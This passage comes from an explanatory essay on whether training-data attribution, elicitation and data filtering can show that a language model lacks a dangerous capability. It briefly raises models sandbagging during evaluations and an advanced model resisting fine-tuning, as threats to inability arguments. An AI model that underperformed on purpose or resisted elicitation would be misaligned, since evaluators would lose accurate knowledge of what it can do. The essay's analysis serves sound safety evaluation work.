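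This disagreement makes little difference to the developer. A capability that was too unreliable to notice can become usable during a stage of training that adds no documents about it. If she traces the capability, she will find practice problems in the reinforcement learning data and the separate steps in the pretraining data.

### Learning grammar from related sentences

Attribution can find this kind of hidden support when researchers know exactly what to look for. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used attribution to explain how language models learn grammatical constructions that are rare in their training data. They looked for indirect evidence, meaning sentences that help a model learn a construction without containing it.

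Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters each on about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia. The models differed only in their starting values. To test them, the researchers used pairs of sentences that are almost identical, except that only one is grammatical. For example, "Carl cures those horses" is correct and "Carl cures that horses" isn't. If $s(x^+)$ and $s(x^-)$ are the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences, the loss they traced is

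$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(x^+) - s(x^-)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Like the chemistry answer with one wrong reagent, the incorrect sentence cancels much of the effect of shared wording.

They did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they ranked the training sentences by influence, excluded those that contained the construction according to handwritten rules, and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then trained new models from scratch without these sentences and, for comparison, others without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

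Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did for every phenomenon in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. The table shows the average accuracy for six of the phenomena on test pairs that were not used to choose the sentences. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without indirect evidence |
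|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives at the front ("It's herself who…") | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| "Only" with words such as "ever" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 |
| "At least" and "at most" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1 | 62.1 | 33.6 |
| "This" or "those" with a noun | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 |

Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result, since removing the 60,000 sentences that best matched the test words usually did little harm.

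Few people would recognise these sentences as the source of the ability. One test uses sentences such as "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", in which "themselves" has to match "actresses" and not the nearer "Alice". One highly ranked sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a plural subject, a matching reflexive and a distracting name between them, but no relative clause. Only about one of the 100 most influential sentences for this phenomenon contained the full construction. For some other phenomena, most of the top 100 did, so a reader's chance of recognising the evidence depends heavily on the capability. Sindlinger and colleagues also found sentences with only partial cues among their top results.

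The largest drops are hard to interpret. Those models started at 55.4 per cent accuracy, barely above chance, and fell to 6.3 per cent, so they had come to prefer the wrong sentence almost every time. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for such poorly learned phenomena, the removal may only have changed the models' preferences about the templates in the test. The drop for "only", from 82 to 42 per cent, is better evidence that a model lost something it had learned.

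The rules for leaving out direct evidence were also imperfect. For three phenomena, Dai and colleagues removed a construction only if it used words from a list. The phrase "those products" counted as indirect evidence for matching "those" with a plural noun, because "products" wasn't on the list. They didn't check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how many of the 60,000 sentences still contained the construction. This particular problem can't explain the result for "only", where the rules covered any sentence with "only" followed by one of 40 expressions.

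For the five phenomena with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison is uneven because the direct evidence was a random sample, while the indirect evidence was the most influential. For some phenomena, much of the direct evidence also stayed in the corpus. The result still shows that an auditor who removed only the obvious examples could miss sentences that mattered more.

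The attribution worked because Dai and colleagues already knew what they were looking for. They had thousands of test pairs, rules for recognising each construction and linguistic theory to interpret the results. Scoring the sentences took 190 hours on graphics processors, and training the models to check the scores took about 5,700 hours on faster ones. A developer who suspects an unknown capability has no such pairs or rules and can't retrain a large model hundreds of times.

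### Unsafe images from a filtered dataset

Researchers can use image generators to test what happens when developers remove every obvious example of something from the training data. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator on 7.94 million images made by other generators. An automatic classifier labelled 96,000 of these images as unsafe, for reasons such as nudity, violence or weapons. The researchers removed them and trained the same kind of model again.

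They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to draw out unsafe images. The model trained on the full dataset produced unsafe images 20.6 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the filtered dataset still produced them 16.6 per cent of the time. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time, whether or not its training data had included any.

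The classifier may have missed some unsafe training images. To check this, Friedrich and colleagues used four classifiers and kept only the images that all four classified as safe. This removed another 14.7 per cent of the dataset, but the new model still produced unsafe images 13.6 per cent of the time. They also found that at least two of the three additional classifiers flagged only 1 per cent of the images that had passed the original filter, which they argue is far too few to explain the unsafe output.

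That argument is weaker than it sounds, because their own experiment shows that small amounts of unsafe data can have large effects. Unsafe images made up only 1.2 per cent of the original dataset, and including them raised the rate by about 4 points. A similar number of missed images could therefore explain the drop from 16.6 to 13.6 per cent. Chance could also explain it, because repeated runs with the ordinary filter gave rates between 11.4 and 20.1 per cent. Missed images are less likely to explain most of the remaining 13.6 per cent.

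Errors in classifying the output also affect the figures. The filtered model's unsafe rate ranges from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent depending on which of the four classifiers is used, but none of them gives a rate close to zero.

The artificial training images could also have had some peculiar effect, so Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on about 1.5 million real web images that had passed the original filter. Its unsafe rate was higher, at 23.1 per cent. The dataset's smaller size probably doesn't explain the increase, because a model trained on half as many artificial images had a rate of 15.3 per cent.

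The system had also learned from data outside the filtered dataset. Its generator relied on a text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers, and other researchers had trained that encoder on their own data. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced it with an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts, the rate of unsafe output fell from 16.6 to 9.6 per cent. The encoder therefore contributed to the unsafe output, but most of that output remained after the change.

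They also looked for a direction in the original encoder's output that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones. Removing it didn't lower the rate, so they concluded that no single direction was responsible. The encoder could still have carried the information in a more complicated form. The training process also used other pretrained networks to judge how realistic the images were, and these may have passed on something from their own training data. Searching the 7.94 million images would not reveal information that came from the encoder or these other networks.

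Friedrich and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is that the generator combines harmless things into unsafe images. This is plausible because image generators can combine things they have only seen apart. But the researchers reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations and didn't test it directly. A direct test would be to remove one of the harmless things, such as a kind of object or pose, and check whether the corresponding unsafe images disappeared.

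The researchers fine-tuned the filtered model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe. This raised the model's unsafe rate from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning made the model better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

Filtering can work much better for other capabilities, as Rathi and Radford found when they removed medical text from a language model's training data. Medical knowledge includes many specific facts that a model can't easily work out from the rest of its data, whereas an unsafe picture may need only a new arrangement of familiar objects.

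## How much does a search that finds nothing tell us?

If the developer traces a hundred dangerous answers through the whole corpus and reads nothing that worries her, she has usually learned something, because absence of evidence is generally evidence of absence. To judge how strong that evidence is, she needs to know how much her search covered. Someone who digs up an entire field and finds no coins has a much better reason to think there are none than someone who digs one trench.

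### The arithmetic of an empty search

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the training data supports some dangerous capability. Because a model gets its capabilities from its data, this is roughly the probability that the model has the capability. Let $d$ be the search's detection power, the probability that it finds support when support exists. Let $f$ be its false alarm rate, the probability that it turns up something that looks like support when there is none. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of support after an empty search is

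$$P(\text{support} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the developer starts with a 20 per cent probability that the data supports the capability, and her search has a power of 36 per cent and never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 have support, and the search misses it in 128 of them. It also finds nothing in the 800 cases without support. Support therefore exists in 128 of the 928 empty searches, so an empty search lowers her probability from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent.

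To get down to 1 per cent, she would need a search that missed only about 8 of the 200 cases, a power of about 96 per cent. Even a power of 80 per cent would leave her at 4.8 per cent.

The starting probability also matters a lot. With the same 36 per cent power, a developer who starts with a 1 per cent probability that the data contains support ends at about 0.6 per cent, and one who starts at 80 per cent ends at about 72 per cent. If somebody reports a very low probability after a weak search, nearly all of their confidence came from what they believed beforehand.

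False alarms make an empty result less informative. If $f$ equals $d$, the search is equally likely to find nothing with or without support, so she learns nothing from an empty result. If $f$ is larger than $d$, an empty result should make her slightly *more* worried. This could happen if most corpora contain alarming but useless pages that the tool ranks highly, while the real support is hard to recognise.

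She could also repeat the search. If eight independent searches, each with 36 per cent power, found nothing, her probability that the data contain support would fall from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent. But a second run with the same tool, the same sample and similar questions will mostly miss what the first run missed, so it adds very little evidence.

### What the search has to get right

Detection power depends on several things going well in sequence. The query has to bring out the capability, the tool has to score the documents that support it, and the ranking has to put at least one of them where the developer will read and recognise it. Multiplying the probabilities gives

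$$d = P(\text{query fits}) \times P(\text{documents scored} \mid \text{query fits}) \times P(\text{documents found} \mid \text{both})$$

If the three factors have invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the power is 0.36, as in the example above. A perfect ranking would raise the power to only 0.72, and an empty search would then leave her probability at 6.5 per cent. For a power of 0.96 with three equal factors, each would have to be almost 0.99.

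Nobody knows the first factor for a capability that no one has seen, because it depends on how many prompts reveal the capability and how well the developer chooses which ones to try. Researchers have measured the last factor, mostly for simple facts.

### How often does a ranking find a stated fact?

The filtering experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues gives some assurance about which sentences mattered. They took the facts the original model got right and the filtered model didn't, so the removed sentences were plausibly responsible for the difference. They then mixed those sentences with five million others and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring results mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland.

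On average, at most 35 per cent of the top ten did so with one corpus and 26 per cent with Wikipedia. In the same test on grammatical patterns, the share ranged from 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself" to 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars".

Most of the wrong results were near misses. With the Wikipedia model and the simplified version of EK-FAC, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were hardly sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

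These figures measure precision, the share of the results that are relevant. Interpreting an empty search requires knowing its recall, the share of the relevant text that the search finds, which precision doesn't measure. The filter removed about 2.35 million sentences from Wikipedia to eliminate the support for 659 facts, or roughly 3,600 sentences per fact, though some of these mentioned only one entity. Ten results could contain at most about 0.3 per cent of the sentences removed for an average fact.

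Precision doesn't determine detection power. If average precision is 26 per cent, every search may have found two or three relevant sentences, in which case the power would be 100 per cent. Or about a quarter of the searches may have returned ten relevant sentences each and the rest none, in which case the power would be 26 per cent.

Ruis and colleagues' study of factual and reasoning questions comes closer to measuring power, because it counted the questions for which at least one of the top 500 documents stated the answer. At least one did for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 per cent with the 35-billion-parameter model. The larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. The researchers used a still larger language model to help read the 500 documents for each question.

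Not all of the misses were failures of the ranking. The sample of 5 million documents may not have contained some of the answers, and the models got half of the factual questions wrong, which may also have lowered the rate. We have better evidence of what the ranking missed for the reasoning questions. The top 500 documents contained the answer for 7.4 per cent of these questions with the smaller model and for none with the larger. But when Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample by keyword, they found documents stating the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. All of these documents ranked outside the top 500.

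Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by scoring all 365 million passages in their corpus for each of about 5,400 facts. TrackStar ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 51.5 per cent of the facts, and BM25, the keyword formula, did so for 84.5 per cent. The figure was 1.5 per cent for a version of the gradient method without equal-length scaling or TrackStar's main curvature correction.

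If each of these rates were the search's full detection power, an empty search would change a 20 per cent starting probability as follows, assuming no false alarms:

| Search | Facts with a stating document found | Probability of support after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Influence ranking, 35-billion-parameter model, top 500 | 30% | 14.9% |
| TrackStar, top 10 | 51.5% | 10.8% |
| Influence ranking, 7-billion-parameter model, top 500 | 55% | 10.1% |
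| BM25, top 10 | 84.5% | 3.7% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, since the questions, corpora and list lengths differ. For the whole-corpus search, a language model decided which passages stated a fact. In a manual check, 13 per cent of the passages it accepted didn't state the fact, and 11 per cent of those it rejected did state it.

The facts in this test link two names, which suits BM25 because it matches words. Many dangerous capabilities have no names to search for. The passages BM25 found also had less effect on the model. One further training step on a TrackStar passage raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as a step on a BM25 passage. BM25's lead is therefore not a reason for the developer to replace attribution with keyword search.

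She could run both searches. If their misses were independent, together they would miss about 7.5 per cent of the facts, and finding nothing with either would lower her probability that the corpus states the fact from 20 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. Their misses probably aren't independent, because a fact that the corpus states only once, in unusual words, is hard for either method to find.

A search method's power can be much higher on a small collection than on a large one. Chang and colleagues also tested an earlier gradient method, TRAK, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. A developer who had validated it only on the small collection would have thought it worked fairly well.

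### Scoring only part of the corpus

Most studies score a sample, as the earlier sections noted. If the sample contains a fraction $s$ of the corpus and $k$ documents state a fact, the probability that at least one of them is in the sample is

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

Sindlinger and colleagues drew five million sentences, about 3.4 per cent of their 146 million training sentences. If only one training sentence stated a fact, a random sample of that size would contain it 3.4 per cent of the time. If ten did, the sample would contain at least one of them 29 per cent of the time. Even with ten such sentences, perfect queries and a perfect ranking, an empty search would lower the developer's estimate of the probability that the data states the fact only from 20 per cent to 15.

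Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by adding each fact's relevant sentences to the sample, which was sensible because they wanted to test the ranking. But the developer can't do this, since she doesn't know which sentences are relevant. Adding them also made the test easier, because the relevant sentences were ranked against about a thirtieth as many others as they would have been in the full corpus.

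A sample is much less likely to miss widespread support than rare support. If 1,000 documents teach the same procedure, a 3.4 per cent sample will almost certainly contain some of them. But their individual scores are likely to be low, so they tend to appear far down the ranking.

### Randomness between training runs

Even without sampling or approximation, a document's effect may be hard to distinguish from chance. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested this in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, using small image classifiers with training sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 photographs. They trained networks ten times with a given image and ten times without it, and used the last five saved versions from every run. They then tested whether the average change in loss on a test image differed from zero.

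When the runs started from different random values, the average $p$-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. A $p$-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero, so most pairs of images showed no clear effect. When only the order of the training batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. Nguyen and colleagues did find a few pairs with effects that could be distinguished from the noise, and they recommend relying on attribution only in such cases.

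A failure to detect an effect isn't evidence that the effect is zero, unless there were enough runs to detect it. By the usual formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect $\delta$ at the 5 per cent level, when results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the developer would need about

$$n \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs with the document and as many without it. If the noise is ten times the effect, that is nearly 1,600 of each.

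Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that influence functions predicted leave-one-out effects badly in earlier studies because those studies used too few runs, and that the method can predict these effects when there are enough runs. In their experiments with image models called vision transformers, influence scores that accounted for randomness also worked better for choosing which training data to remove. If they are right, noisy tests explain part of the poor record of influence functions, and averaging scores over several models would raise detection power.

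The developer has one model, and training another for every set of scores would be far too expensive. There is also no single correct average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the most influential data can change with how one measures the difference between two distributions of models.

### Scores taken at the end of training

Most influence methods use gradients from the finished model, which can be tiny for anything the model has learned thoroughly, like the handwritten zeros that Hammoudeh and Lowd planted. By the $1-p$ rule given earlier, a token with a probability of 0.1 early in training has a gradient of 0.9. By the end of training, its probability may be 0.999 and its gradient 0.001, which is 900 times smaller.

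Scaling every gradient to the same length helped with the zeros, but it may help less with text. In a passage of 500 tokens, perhaps only one completes the fact. Once the model knows the fact, the other 499 tokens supply most of the passage's gradient, and scaling enlarges their contribution along with that of the token that completes the fact.

One result from Chang and colleagues fits this explanation. For the most common facts, whose two entities appeared together at least 10,000 times, TrackStar found fewer passages stating the fact than it did for moderately common ones. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top result was a note about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned such facts early, leaving only small gradients at the end of training. They also point to oddities in the test questions,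 and didn't separate the two causes. If small gradients are part of the reason, a search that finds nothing could be least reliable for the facts the model has learned best.

The finished model also contains no record of when it read each document. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that ordinary influence functions give two copies of a document the same score wherever they appeared in training. They estimate something more specific: what would have happened if one document had been missing from one particular training step. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the step size, $H_t$ the curvature of the loss on that step's batch and $T$ the final step. If the model read document $z$ at step $s$, leaving it out would change the final loss on query $q$ by about

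$$\eta_s \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(q;\theta_T)^{\top} \Bigl[\, \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \Bigr] \nabla \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_s)$$

The gradient on the right is now taken at the step when the model trained on the document. The product in the middle accounts for the later steps, each of which can remove part of the change that the document made. If every later step removed a thousandth of what was left, less than 0.005 per cent of the change would remain after 10,000 steps.

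How much influence an early document loses during training depends on the later data. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an early page on quantum computing keeps much of its influence if few similar pages follow, but loses most of it if many do. Accounting for when a document appears in training therefore doesn't solve the problem of interchangeable documents.

One study measured the average influence of training batches on general prediction for Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1 per cent of its usual corpus. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, then rose again towards the end. Choosing better data in only the first 4 per cent of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. These are averages for one small model, so they are weak evidence about any particular capability. But they suggest that a tool applied only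 to the finished model may be a poor guide to what happened early in training.

### What counts as a low score?

Suppose the developer's highest score is 0.08. She can't tell whether that is low without knowing what scores to expect when the data supports the capability and when it doesn't.

Even pure noise produces some high scores, and the highest scores rise as the corpus grows. If the scores of unrelated documents followed a bell curve, the highest of five million would typically be about 5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 365 million nearly 6. A threshold that works for one corpus may not work for a larger one or for a different kind of question.

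A highly ranked document may not be relevant either. When Chang and colleagues traced the correct answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the first result was an advertisement for a podcast about films and comics. Sindlinger and colleagues set no threshold, remarking that a fixed one would need its own justification. They checked whether the relevant sentences scored higher on average than the rest.

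Lawyers and copyright holders face the reverse problem. They want to prove that a company trained a model on a certain text, often by showing that the model predicts the text suspiciously well, which is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a result means little unless we know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company can find this out, and even the company would have to train another model to do so.

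A common substitute is to test the model on other texts that it certainly didn't train on. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this can fail. Suppose a model that never saw text $x$ still has a loss of 0 on it half the time, by luck, and a loss of 1 otherwise. On every other unseen text, the loss is always 1. A test that treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training will then have a false alarm rate of 50% on $x$, but zero on the other texts.

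The developer could make the same mistake in reverse. She might show that her tool gives high scores to the sources of ordinary chemistry facts, then conclude that a low score for a dangerous procedure means the procedure has no source. But the procedure may differ from those facts in ways that affect the score. For example, it may be rarer, or the model may have learned it from different kinds of text.

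One remedy Zhang and colleagues propose is to choose the test text at random. Suppose a publisher adds one of 1,000 equally likely codes to an article, and a model ranks the codes by how well it predicts them. If the model never saw the article, the true code will land in the top ten at most 1 per cent of the time, and we can know this without training a second model.

The developer could adapt the idea by writing 1,000 invented procedures before training and putting a random half of them in the corpus. She could use the scores for the procedures she left out, which have no direct support, to measure the tool's false alarm rate. With the ones she included, she could measure its detection power, which is how often it finds a source that she knows is there. Both measurements would apply only to documents like the ones she wrote.

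### Power measured on documents that state the answer

A planted document is easier to find than most real support. It states the procedure openly, so the developer recognises it. Because she wrote it, she knows which question to ask and what the answer should look like. None of this is true of the indirect evidence in the grammar experiments, where removing sentences that didn't contain a construction made models worse at it.

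The published measurements have the same bias. Sindlinger and colleagues say that their test needs properties found in particular training examples, and that a model may instead acquire a property from many examples in combination. They also tested the rankings only on facts that the model lost when they removed the sentences about those facts. For Wikipedia, that was 261 of the 659 facts the original model knew, and the filtered model still knew the other 398. The test therefore left out any facts that the model could work out from related text, which a search for explicit statements is most likely to miss.

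Suppose the developer plants her procedures and her search finds 95 per cent of them. If she uses that figure as her detection power, an empty search lowers her probability that dangerous support exists from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But suppose that dangerous support is equally likely to be explicit or indirect, and that her search would find 95 per cent of the explicit kind but only 20 per cent of the indirect kind. That last figure is a guess, since nobody has measured it. Her overall detection power is then 57.5 per cent, and an empty search lowers her probability only to 9.6 per cent.

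The search also changes which kind of support she should worry about. The two kinds were equally likely before the search, but indirect support now accounts for about 94 per cent of the remaining probability of support, and repeating the search would do little to reduce that probability.

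## What would count as evidence that a capability is absent?

The developer can try to make the model do the dangerous thing instead of inferring what it can do from its training data. If the model fails, she still has to explain why the failure is a sign of safety. Researchers have described what that explanation requires in proposals for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries already use safety cases.

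### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break an inability argument into six claims:

1. A red team, whose members play the attacker, has identified how users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those strategies either.
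3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will remain incapable throughout its deployment, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the AI system itself.

None of these claims refers to training data. The developer might bring it in to support the claim that fine-tuning reliably brings out ability. She has seen the model fail, and she has to show that it lacked the ability rather than that she tested it badly. She wouldn't have to trust her tests if she could prove that the corpus gave the model nothing to learn the ability from, but attribution can't prove this. It also depends on queries she thought of, so her search has probably missed any capability that her tests missed.

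*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes the same problem in a template for arguing that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. The template claims that there was no "underelicitation", meaning that the evaluators drew out the model's abilities as fully as the risk requires. This could be false because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The template assumes, without evidence, that there are no other important reasons. It also lists ways the claim could fail despite a careful evaluation. For example, a hostile state might get more out of the model by fine-tuning it on a private database of software vulnerabilities.

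Sandbagging is the best reason to search the training data as well as test the model. Even if a model conceals an ability during testing, it can't remove documents from the corpus, so a data search is a useful second source of evidence, though it can miss relevant documents.

### Elicitation with a stated budget

Suppose the developer's chemist writes 200 worked solutions to the proxy tasks. The developer fine-tunes the model on 150 of them and gives it a web browser and other tools. The model then attempts each of the remaining 50 tasks a hundred times and fails every time.

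This is better evidence than an empty search because it doesn't depend on how the data supported the capability. The support might be a single page, a million weak contributions or two harmless facts that the model combined. In each case, the resulting capability would be in the model's weights, which the developer is testing. She also needs to recognise only a successful answer, which is usually easier than recognising the documents that made it possible.

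She can also measure the detection power of elicitation by training models to hide a known ability and counting how often her procedure recovers it. Deeb and Roger's attack on unlearned models is close to such a measurement, and it recovered most of the unlearned knowledge that came from pretraining.

Fine-tuning can still miss an ability. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons:

- The model might be able to do the task in a different way from the one the demonstrations show.
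- The optimisation might fail.
- There might be too few examples, or too little variety among them.
- A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

Some researchers call fine-tuning on demonstrations the gold standard for inability arguments, but they also say its assumptions are poorly understood. If reinforcement learning fails to elicit a capability, that is weaker evidence of its absence, because the method mainly strengthens successful behaviour and has little to strengthen if the model never succeeds.

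The developer should therefore report how hard she tried. She can say that the model failed 50 tasks after fine-tuning on 150 demonstrations, with a hundred attempts at each task, but not that it can't do them, because someone with 10,000 demonstrations might get a different result. Goemans and colleagues recommend trying new prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement, and setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for techniques the evaluators don't know about.

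Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the task. If the model can't even balance the equations for a synthesis, a somewhat better prompt is unlikely to make it a competent chemist. If it gets nine of the ten steps right, its failure on the whole task is much less reassuring.

Another problem is that heavy fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as reveal one. If the model succeeds only after reading 100 million words of chemistry, it may have learned the chemistry during the test. A failure after that much training is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. A success is easier to interpret if the developer also trains a model that never sees the subject and compares the two.

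### Removing biology from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data that left out biology relevant to weapons, to see whether the models would remain ignorant of it. They tested this with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about harmless knowledge related to dangerous work.

Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier then selected which of the others to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in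 the main training stage.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test questions, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they presented the options separately and measured the probability the model assigned to each. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no noticeable loss.

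The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the excluded subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The articles probably taught the models little about the test questions, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept most of the knowledge, while the filtered models had little to recover.

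This is strong evidence that removing a broad subject from the training data can keep a model from learning it. It is far stronger than a list of harmless-looking documents, because the researchers changed the data, trained new models and tried hard to make them succeed.

The fine-tuning text still amounted to only about 0.06 per cent of the original training tokens, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think getting good data may be an attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

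The filtered models could also use information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. Anyone making an inability argument for a filtered model therefore has to specify whether the model can search the web. If it can, an attacker could read the same pages without its help, so the extra danger may be limited.

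A search of the training data for accurate information can miss text that raises a model's test scores. O'Brien and colleagues tried to further reduce their filtered models' knowledge of biology by fine-tuning them on biology papers that another language model had rewritten to be false. The models' test scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, so the models may have improved at taking the test without learning more biology.

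Filtering seems to work less well for some behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data with toxic text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. This explanation fits the case of the image generator that kept producing unsafe pictures after filtering.

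### Removing individual words

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge in a more targeted way, using a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document and training models on the rest. In one version, which they call loss masking, the model could still use the marked tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder. They compared both versions with removing whole documents, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

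They measured the effect by asking how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. If $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C'$ is the computation at which an unfiltered model has the same loss on medical text, the slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest models, replacing the tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, and removing documents gave one of about 30 times. Models trained with either method scored near chance on two medical exams, and the token-filtered models lost only a little of their biology knowledge. When asked ordinary health questions, the token-filtered models gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

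The figure of 7,000 is probably less certain than it looks. Rathi and Radford scaled the training data with model size, so computation grew with roughly the square of the size, and the largest model would have used about 870 times as much as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore seems to require extending the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because the gap between token and document filtering is large.

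Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model, so none of the methods made relearning impossible. A 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had gone through unlearning if placeholders had replaced the medical words, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The difference between placeholders and masking suggests that a model can learn something useful from words it reads only as context.

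The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11 per cent of the time, and filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford added random errors to its labels. They acknowledge that the classifier identifies medical content, so it could miss tokens that contribute to medical ability but don't look medical. Filtering has worked better as models get larger, but this trend could reverse if larger models learn from the few examples that the filter misses.

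Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained billion-parameter models on a filtered corpus and, at intervals during pretraining, deliberately made them worse at the unwanted medical knowledge. These models then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to reach an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers as models trained with filtering alone. A model may therefore learn slowly during fine-tuning because it lacks the knowledge, because its earlier training made it slow to learn that subject, or both.

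### Retraining without the suspect data

Both filtering studies are large retraining tests. The developer can run her own by removing every document she suspects, training a new model, and applying the same elicitation to the original and the new one. She can learn something about the removed documents from the comparison only if at least one of the models can do the task.

Retraining a model without some of its data can also support a claim of absence, but only for the new model. If the new model fails every task despite strong elicitation, that is evidence that the remaining data doesn't give a model the capability, at least at the level of effort tried. The original model is as capable as before, so a developer who wants to rely on the result has to deploy the new one.

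The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Training one *Deep Ignorance* model took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 16,000 hours. Five training runs with the suspect documents and five without, to allow for randomness, would take about 160,000 hours on the same processor and test only one set of documents.

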